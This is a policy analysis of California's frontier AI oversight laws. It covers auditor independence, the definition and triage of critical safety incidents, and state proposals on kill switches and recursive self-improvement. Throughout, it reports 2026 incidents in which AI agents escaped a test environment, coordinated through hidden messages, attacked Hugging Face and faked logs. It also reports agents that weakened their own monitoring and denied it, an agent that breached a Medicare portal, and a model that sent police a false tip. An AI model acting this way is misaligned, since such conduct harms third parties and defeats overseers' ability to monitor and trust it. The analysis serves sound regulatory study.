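The veto is the most damaging of the terms METR accepted in October. Anthropic did not use it, so readers can judge that review on its merits. But if developers generally hold vetoes, the public will see only the reviews that developers allow and will not know how many others were blocked. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would be stricter on developers than its October terms. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including any concerns about how the company behaved during the review. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do their review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

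Neither California law gives an auditor a right to see anything. The developer decides what to share, and a designated organisation must accept those terms or decline the work. Anthropic's proposal sets out a reasonable minimum: the unredacted risk report and system cards, the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Even that would not let the auditor randomly sample the company's logs, which is necessary to check many statements about monitoring.

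Auditors also have a financial reason to please the developers that pay them. SB 813 allows a designated organisation to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying more for a favourable assessment, but not from hiring a friendlier auditor the next year. An auditor with a $2 million yearly contract would feel that pressure even if the developer never mentioned it, and with so few large frontier developers, losing one client could be ruinous. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund from which a public body hires and assigns the auditors.

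AB 1405 has stronger rules on employment, though legislators weakened one of them. An auditor may not assign someone to audit a company if that person had a significant role there in the same subject during the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and then immediately apply to work there. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff if they report misconduct by the auditor, but not if they report that the developer has lied.

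The people who write the standards will have interests too. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals know enough to spot each other's weak tests and have some incentive to do so, but they also share an interest in standards they can all easily meet. The quality of the standards will therefore depend heavily on how many of the other members can follow a technical argument.

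There may not be enough people qualified to do this work. Singer and colleagues want California to develop a "robust verification ecosystem", but the field is small. Conrad Stosz and Dean Ball, for example, contributed to both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the Carnegie study. Demand is growing quickly. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies. If the state certifies organisations faster than they can train staff, their audits will miss many problems even if they look thorough.

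Outside evaluators can also cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. SB 813 sensibly lists cybersecurity lapses among the grounds the agency must consider for suspending or removing a verification organisation.

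More staff will not be enough, because there are too many records for people to read. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and the first stage of that search flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts. Anthropic used Claude instead, and found no further cases as serious as the original four. Independent auditors will have to rely on AI in the same way. When they check whether Claude has misbehaved, they should use a model that Anthropic did not build for at least some of the reading.

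## What counts as an incident, and how reports are sorted

Audits can find weak safeguards before anything goes wrong, and the state is supposed to learn from incident reports when safeguards have failed. Safeguards failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 10 August a senior Cal OES official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Whether Snow was right depends on a few words in the act's definition of a critical safety incident.

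### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out the definition in its analysis of the final bill. An event must fit at least one of four descriptions:

- Compromised weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
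- Loss of control: someone loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception: a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The injury requirement decides most cases involving compromised weights or loss of control. One injury, such as a broken wrist, is enough, because the act sets no minimum number of victims for these two categories. Financial damage does not count toward either. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of equipment without injuring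 anyone, the incident would not be reportable as a loss of control. It would not qualify as a catastrophe either, since the threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview of the law includes "major property damage" under loss of control, but the act does not.

The catastrophic harm category is harder to interpret. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises when more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured, or the damage has passed $1 billion. But the act refers only to "harm", without saying how much. Suppose a model gives someone expert help with a nerve agent, and three people are injured before the police step in. A lawyer could argue that this is enough, because the risk was of mass death and some harm resulted. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting would say that the catastrophe never happened. The category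 would be far more useful if a court agreed with the lawyer.

Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so it is the state's best chance of an early warning. But it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls. A model that openly switches off a monitor may not qualify, because it may not have deceived anyone, and one that lies to a customer or a police officer doesn't qualify, because it has deceived someone other than its developer.

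The exception for evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often test whether they can get a model to deceive them, and Cal OES would gain little from a report each time they succeeded. The exception would not apply if a model falsified its records during a test of its mathematical ability.

The final condition is the vaguest because the act does not specify a baseline for deciding whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". A developer could compare the model with its predecessor, or with what its staff believed about the same model the day before. The condition also uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion again, but here the developer has to estimate whether harm could reach it.

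### Deadlines and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 1047 would have allowed only 72 hours. The act's reporting section, reproduced by CounselStack, calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report.

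Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. The act also doesn't specify whether the period starts when a company notices an event or when it determines that the event fits the definition. The difference could be weeks if investigators have to reconstruct what a model did.

If a developer learns that a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An emergency rule should work before anyone is injured, but this one covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm to have happened. If a model has escaped control and is breaking into a hospital's computers, but nobody has been hurt, the rule applies only if the model has also deceived its developer. Any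 sensible company would call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.

A developer does not have to send the emergency notice to Cal OES, so it could call the police on the first day and send its report to Cal OES on the fifteenth.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Before sharing a report with another part of government, Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The section does not require anyone to tell victims about an incident.

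The yearly summary, due from January 2027, covers the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the previous summary. These will be difficult to anonymise because so few companies build frontier models. If the summary described agents escaping from a cybersecurity test in July, readers would know which company was involved. Cal OES may be tempted to give little more than totals, but legislators would learn almost nothing from a total of two or three incidents.

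### Four cases from 2026

None of the four incidents below plainly qualifies as a critical safety incident on the facts made public. Two are arguable.

| Incident | Death or injury? | Did a model deceive its developer to defeat controls? | Materially increased catastrophic risk? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | None reported | Probably, by faking activity logs | Arguable | Arguable |
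| OpenAI agent breaches Australian Medicare portal, June | None reported | No sign of it | Doubtful | No |
| OpenAI agents weaken their own monitoring, disclosed in October | None reported | Perhaps, since one denied what it had done | Arguable | Arguable |
| Claude model sends police a false tip, July | None reported | No, the false statement went to the police | No | No |

An incident in any of the four categories must also involve a frontier model, and the companies have not published the computing figures that would show whether these models qualify.

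The attack on Hugging Face began with an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, were trying to steal the answers to the test and exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. According to Mission Local, they left secret messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. A letter from several states' attorneys general (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 "attacker actions".

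OpenAI had clearly lost control of the agents, but the loss-of-control category does not apply without an injury. The compromised-weights category does not apply either, whatever the agents reached on Hugging Face's servers. Nothing made public suggests losses close to $1 billion. Snow's statement to the legislature was therefore right about three of the four categories.

His argument about deception was weaker. According to an independent investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a deceptive technique that undermines monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skill, not dishonesty towards the developer. The attack also took place on a real company's servers, well outside anything OpenAI had designed.

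The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the act lists both as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI could reply, with some justification, that the agents were trying to get test answers, and that stealing them is far less serious than killing 50 people. But the agents' methods matter more than this particular goal, because hundreds of agents that can coordinate, break into a company and falsify the record would be dangerous with almost any other.

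Timing may explain why Cal OES did not see it this way. Snow may not have known about the faked logs when he spoke on 10 August, because METR and Redwood did not publish their report until late August. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant developers to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true but does not address the deception. An official's remark at a hearing does not bind a court, though OpenAI could cite it as evidence that it was reasonable not to file a report.

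The agents that weakened their own monitoring present a similar difficulty. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. In two cases described by ABC News that month, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

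These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations does not apply. The agent that did not lie probably falls outside the definition, because disabling a monitor is not in itself deceptive. The agent that lied is a closer case. Its denial came after the monitoring was already weaker, so OpenAI could argue that the lie concealed the subversion but did not cause it. But if the lie delayed the repair, it helped keep the monitoring weak, and it would be odd to treat it differently from a lie told beforehand. OpenAI would still have to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, without being able to explain the model's behaviour.

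In a clearer case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal in June belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No category fits without an injury or any sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The location doesn't matter because the definition is not limited to harm in California.

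A false tip from a Claude model does not qualify as a critical safety incident, for several reasons. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted invented information in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked the tip as spam. Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. Haiku is also the smallest model in Anthropic's range and may well fall below the computing threshold. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but this one would not qualify even if a larger model had sent the tip.

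The case could easily have become a reportable incident. If the police had believed the tip and injured an innocent person during an arrest, a frontier model's developer might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model's behaviour would have been exactly the same. An injury requirement makes the duty to report depend partly on luck, which is a serious defect in a law meant to gather evidence about models.

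### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's most forceful response to the Hugging Face attack came through laws other than its frontier AI law. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

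The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while it trains and experiments on them. It had assured the public that it kept these experiments under strict control, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

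The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that other agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations.

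The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state mainly argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an old claim that governments have traditionally used against things like polluted water and blocked roads. Bonta argues that the company's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, Boone reported. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to the complaint's title.

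The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional because it depends on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. To accept the nuisance claim, a court would have to apply an old doctrine to software tests that usually harm nobody. But the nuisance claim has an advantage over SB 53's incident rules, because the state can argue that a continuing danger to the public is unlawful even if nobody has been injured yet.

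OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Anthropic's four incidents of unauthorised access support his first point. If every laboratory has the problem, a court may be slower to find that OpenAI was unusually careless. But OpenAI's assurances to the public could still be false even if other companies had similar failures, and its improvements after July do not change what it is alleged to have done before then.

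Neither the complaint's title page nor its introduction mentions SB 53, and the introduction does not explain the choice of laws. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 in its unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

There are likely reasons for this besides the weak remedies already described. The state could not have claimed that OpenAI unlawfully failed to report the attack without contradicting what Cal OES told the legislature in August. SB 53's ban on false statements fits the facts better, but it has the good-faith exception and covers only statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework. Under the unfair competition law, the state can challenge a misleading statement about security without connecting it to a possible catastrophe.

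Other states cited similar laws. In August the coalition of attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Through their letter and California's subpoenas, officials tried to obtain, after the event, facts that a broader reporting duty might have given them automatically.

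### How Cal OES could sort the reports

Singer and colleagues single out triage as one of the early design choices. Triage means deciding which reports need attention first and what should happen to each. The act requires Cal OES to review every developer's report but does not say how. A workable process would have six steps: taking in the report, assessing its severity, assessing its urgency, notifying others, asking follow-up questions and publishing lessons. The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of such a process, even though Cal OES did not consider it reportable.

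At intake, staff check that the report is complete and connect it with any others about the same event. Members of the public, including companies whose systems a model has attacked, can also file reports. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the intrusion before OpenAI did. Under the act, Cal OES "may" review reports from the public but doesn't have to, so it could review a developer's report before a victim's better informed one. Cal OES could avoid this by giving reports from apparent victims the same review as developers' reports.

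Staff then assess severity, preferably with separate ratings for actual and potential harm. If they rated only actual harm, an injury caused by a malfunctioning warehouse robot could rank above the attack on Hugging Face. The attack would score low or moderate on that rating, but reviewers would see from its high rating for potential harm why it deserved attention.

Urgency is separate from severity, because a very serious event may already be over. If someone stole a model's weights last month, the state needs to investigate carefully. If an agent is loose now, the report needs to reach the right people within the hour, even if the damage so far is trivial. An attack of 17,000 actions over two and a half days averages nearly five actions a minute, and it would be over long before a report filed on the last permitted day arrived.

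The next step is to decide who else must know. Other developers may have the same software flaw, and victims may not have noticed the intrusion. The act lets Cal OES pass reports to other parts of the state government and to the federal government, but does not mention sharing them with companies or foreign governments. Even if the Medicare breach had been reportable, Australia might have heard about it only if the federal government had passed on the report. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. California could help by agreeing with federal officials in advance on who will notify a foreign government and how quickly.

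The act gives Cal OES the least support when it needs to ask follow-up questions. A developer can satisfy the reporting section with a short statement, and that section does not expressly allow Cal OES to demand more. For the attack on Hugging Face, officials would want to know when OpenAI first saw warning signs, who decided to continue the test, and which safeguards failed. The public investigation did not answer these questions. METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their work covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

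The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, as his office did here, but a subpoena is a slow and hostile way to ask a technical question. A standard list of follow-up questions would be a modest improvement. Companies could refuse to answer, but a refusal would help Cal OES decide whether to refer the matter to the Attorney General.

Finally, someone has to draw lessons from the individual reports, and the yearly summary could help by grouping incidents by cause as well as by type. A finding such as "Three incidents began with an agent finding an unintended route to the internet" could be published without identifying anyone and would still be specific enough for an engineer to act on. Cal OES could send urgent lessons to developers before the January summary, as soon as it had removed the identifying details.

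### What Cal OES has received

Cal OES has built a secure online portal for the act. Developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, and developers can also use it to submit their summaries about internal use. The page doesn't describe a scale for ranking reports or give the number received.

The number of incident reports could be zero. At the August hearing, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that when the law passed no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", although her committee had examined the bill. Confidentiality is part of the reason compliance is unclear. If Cal OES receives no report about an incident,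 outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company broke the law or correctly decided it had nothing to report.

Cal OES could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of reports it receives each quarter, even when it is zero. The count would not reveal trade secrets, and it would show legislators whether the definition was producing any reports months before they received the yearly summary.

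If developers reported none of the year's known incidents, the first summary may not mention the Hugging Face attack. Legislators learned of the attack from OpenAI's announcement, which SB 53 did not require, and held a hearing 20 days later. They could have known much less if the company had chosen not to announce it.

### Too few reports or too many

A narrow definition produces few reports, each of which is likely to matter. Cal OES can review them properly, and developers do not have to notify the state whenever an agent behaves strangely. But the state then learns mainly from disasters and hears nothing about near misses, which are more common and can expose the same weaknesses before anyone is hurt.

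A very broad definition would produce too many reports. If the law had required one for each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged in its search, the important ones would have been lost among the rest. Developers worried about penalties might also report anything that could qualify, and a large collection of detailed reports about security failures would be an attractive target for hackers.

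California is far from having that problem. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General, the state would receive 400 reports. If an expert needed two days to review each one, the work would take 800 days a year, or about four full-time staff. An emergency agency might find it hard to hire four qualified people, but the expense is small compared with the harm of missing a serious pattern.

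The number of reports also depends on how precisely the law defines an incident. A duty to report any "significant" misbehaviour would encourage both overreporting and evasion, because it is unclear what the word covers. A more precise rule could require a report whenever a model that a developer is testing or using internally gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system. A developer could usually apply that rule within a day. It would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, as well as Anthropic's four incidents, without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. It would not cover the weakened monitoring, so the deception category would still be necessary. Legislators could also remove the injury requirement for stolen weights, since a developer should know that such a theft is serious even if nobody has been hurt.

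Developers could report serious events individually and list minor ones in a short log every three months, when large developers normally send Cal OES their summaries about internal use. Staff could then see a sudden rise in small failures without having to open a file for each one.

Cal OES might invite voluntary reports of near misses before the law changes, but developers have reasons to decline. The form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, and answering it amounts to admitting that it does. The act's exemption from public records requests applies to reports of critical safety incidents, so a report of something less serious might not be protected unless another exemption covered it. The reporting section also doesn't bar the Attorney General from using a voluntary report against the company that sent it. Legislators would probably have to give some protection to honest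 early reports, while still allowing the state to punish concealment.

SB 1047, an earlier bill, might have produced more information. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress partly on his record on AI. But his claim is plausible, because the bill would have given the state several ways to learn about a company's failures, including yearly outside audits.

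Singer and colleagues call on California to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". They expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. The events of 2026 strongly support their call. Most of what California knows about the year's incidents came from victims, outside researchers, the companies' own announcements and an investigation by prosecutors. The reporting system that the legislature created for this purpose has not yet been shown to have contributed anything.

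When Mission Local asked about the law's gaps, Newsom's spokesperson said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true of incident reporting, because the Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. Newsom has since issued an order aimed at widening the incident definition, but the act's wording remains in force until the legislature changes it.

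## AI that builds AI, and the move towards state-set standards

SB 53 produces most of its information when a company releases a model or when a model hurts somebody. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research to the point that models build their own successors, could advance far before either happened. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to respond to the "novel challenges" it poses, and warn of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway increase in what AI can do. Their summary does not propose a particular response, but a state agency has since recommended several, including a power to limit the practice.

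### Research that happens before any release

A company could automate its research for months without releasing anything. Its staff would use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments, producing a stronger model that could take over more of the work. The public would see no transparency report until the company deployed one of these models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined in 2026 how close companies are to this point. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032. IFP found good evidence of rapid progress in software engineering, but less evidence of progress in "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. However, it cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which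 Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent.

IFP also cites data showing that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every seven months. Between one yearly review of a safety framework and the next, it would therefore grow by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3.

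It would grow about elevenfold over two years, which is roughly how long an incident can take to lead to a new law in California. Neither figure includes any speedup from AI contributing to its own development.

If it does, the intervals between models could shrink. Suppose a company needs six months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 25%. The first four models would take 6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. By the fourth, the company could start and finish a model between two quarterly reports to the state.

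Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate like this. As of August 2026, independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own tests suggested a steeper trend with its Mythos models. IFP points out that full automation might only keep the existing trend going, and that a shortage of data could limit it. This uncertainty strengthens the case for getting figures from inside the companies, because tests of released models would reveal any acceleration late.

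According to IFP, automated research could increase risk by producing dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared defences and by reducing human oversight of the work. IFP also warns of a growing gap between the models a company uses itself and those it sells, which could give the company a great deal of power. A law that relies on release documents is poorly suited to revealing that gap.

### What SB 53 asks about internal use

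Legislators anticipated part of this problem and required large frontier developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks, including how they review safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. These developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. Brookings counts these summaries as part of a "continuous feedback loop" between companies and regulators.

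The loop depends heavily on what companies choose to assess. *SB 53* provides for summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. A company would have to carry out regular assessments if it promised them in its framework, but it decides whether to make that promise.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further because it omits a sudden increase in how fast a company can build stronger models. A federal bill released in November would add a category for recursive self-improvement, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

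A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without telling the state what share of its research is done by AI, how much computing power it devotes to automating that research, or how often a person checks the AI's work.

OpenAI has shown that a company can report some of this. On 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a working year of 230 days.

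The success rate doubled in seven months, so a state that collected the figure every March would still have had 23 per cent on file in November.

The success rate on tasks given to AI agents does not measure the share of research that AI does. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research tasks and its staff give 300 of them to agents, which complete 46 per cent. The agents have done 138 tasks, or about 14 per cent of the total. If the staff give them 900 of 1,000 tasks the next quarter and the success rate stays the same, the agents do 414, or about 41 per cent. Automated research has tripled, but the reported success rate has not changed. A useful reporting rule would require both the success rate and the share of research that AI does.

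OpenAI also chose what to measure, and it can stop publishing at any time. Hashim and colleagues call its figures less alarming than a recent report on how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's work, but a proper comparison would require both companies to measure in the same way. A legislature could require companies to use common measures without deciding how much automation is too much.

### Executive Order N-9-26

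Newsom signed the order on 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. In it, the State of California brought forward deadlines under the two new audit laws and gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consult national experts and Cal OES, and consider at least four possible changes:

- requiring large frontier developers to embed designated verification organisations in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
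- requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outsiders regularly confirming that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent ones.

The order asked whether these changes were technically feasible and likely to work. It did not itself require any company to build a shutoff, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

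Three of the four, all except the kill switch, would have kept to the logic of "trust but verify", by checking what companies had written or by telling the state more about their failures. Even the standards for checking companies' documents would have been left to the judgement of a verification organisation, not the state. The order did not mention recursive self-improvement, although its preamble noted that some company leaders wanted to "pace" AI development.

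### The state's recommendations

The Government Operations Agency published its answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, and it went beyond the questions asked. Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. None is among the Carnegie study's named writers or advisers. The report contains only recommendations, most of which would not bind any company unless the legislature passed them.

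The central recommendation, as the Governor of California summarises it, is that the state, "not companies themselves", should set standards that all AI companies must follow. A common minimum would give companies less reason to write vague frameworks. It would also keep careful companies from losing business to rivals that skip the same precautions.

The main objection is again that officials may choose bad standards and then be stuck with them. Companies might also treat a minimum standard as all they need to do. The seriousness of these problems depends on the standard. Officials still have little basis for setting the exact test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. But even without a theory of what makes AI dangerous, they could require a company to confirm, before starting a hacking test, that the test has no route to the internet. That rule addresses the failure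 behind both OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents.

When Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 against copying SB 53 at the federal level, it suggested that agencies could start setting formal standards, drawing on the best practices in companies' own commitments. In California, an agency could draw on the published frameworks. An agency could also update its standards without waiting for a new bill.

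The phrase "all AI companies" is too broad. Taken literally, it would include a three-person start-up with a homework chatbot, which SB 53 deliberately excludes. The state report is more precise about the upper tier. According to a comment from AVERI in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a company that invests heavily in AI research would count as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would extend the category to well-funded laboratories with few customers.

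Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Testing and verification before release matter more for recursive self-improvement than any audit at release, because an evaluator inside the laboratory could see a model taking over research before the company had a product to announce. AVERI wants the new verification organisations to give first priority to monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement.

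The state would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or expertise, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article. The article quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the report, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. This is a large omission because evaluators who work in a company's offices every day will probably feel more pressure than those who visit once a year. They will also have more access to secrets that somebody might want to steal.

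The report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. This would raise money from the right companies, but it would widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a cursory one. A charge based on a company's spending on AI would avoid that.

Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes layered interventions. Officials might, for example, first order a company to cut an agent's internet access, then to suspend the model's internal use, and only then to withdraw it from customers. The layers matter because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, and shutting it off suddenly could hurt people.

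A lawyer quoted by Newsweek compared a kill switch to a fire extinguisher. The comparison fits a requirement to have a kill switch, but the power to order a shutdown is more like a fire marshal's power to close a building, and a mistaken order could be very expensive. Legislators would need to specify who can give the order, on what evidence, and how quickly a company can appeal.

The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. The duty to have a tested shutdown procedure might have helped once OpenAI knew, but better monitoring would have helped more. The order also could not contain copies of a model that the developer no longer controls, such as published or stolen weights. The power would be most useful in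 a dispute over recursive self-improvement, where a company might know exactly what its models were doing and want to continue.

The state would gain the power to limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The governor's office describes the limit as a cap that officials would have the power to impose but might never use, though Bullock described it as a ban.

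Disclosure is the easier half to defend, because computing is simpler to measure than "research" and officials would at least know where to look if it rose steeply. But a more efficient model can do the same research with less computing, so officials should also collect the share of tasks AI completes.

The cap is harder to design. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". A company could avoid that definition by having an engineer spend ten minutes approving the model's plan. If lawmakers instead limited any use of AI to design AI, they would restrict ordinary coding tools and might also restrict automated safety research, such as the project in which Anthropic's models did much better than people.

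IFP proposes a more workable approach, in which policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to shift computing and staff to safety research or to putting existing AI to wider use. IFP thinks research could still go much faster than today under such a policy, and it warns against deciding lightly to slow AI, given the possible benefits for medicine and economic growth. It also wants any policy to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries. A limit in California alone might create such a disadvantage if less cautious developers could do the same work elsewhere.

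The best argument for granting the power early is that if legislators wait for clear evidence of runaway progress before writing a bill, the research may have advanced several generations by then. But without thresholds, companies wouldn't know when to expect a cap and officials would be open to political pressure. The legislature should therefore require the state to publish thresholds before imposing a cap, except in an emergency.

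The state report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. It would shorten the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Both changes would strengthen the current law, though a company still could not report an incident it had not noticed.

### Where the report departs from the Carnegie study

The two documents agree on the need for better verification and incident reporting. They differ on who should write the rules.

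| Question | Carnegie study's summary | State report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety practices? | Companies design and disclose them | The state sets a minimum for all | Replaces company-set rules, up to the minimum |
| Who checks them? | Government bodies, with a "robust verification ecosystem" | Licensed auditors, whose work is mandatory | Extends "verify" |
| What does the state learn about incidents? | "Sufficient information" on serious ones | Expanded reports, most within 48 hours | Extends "verify" |
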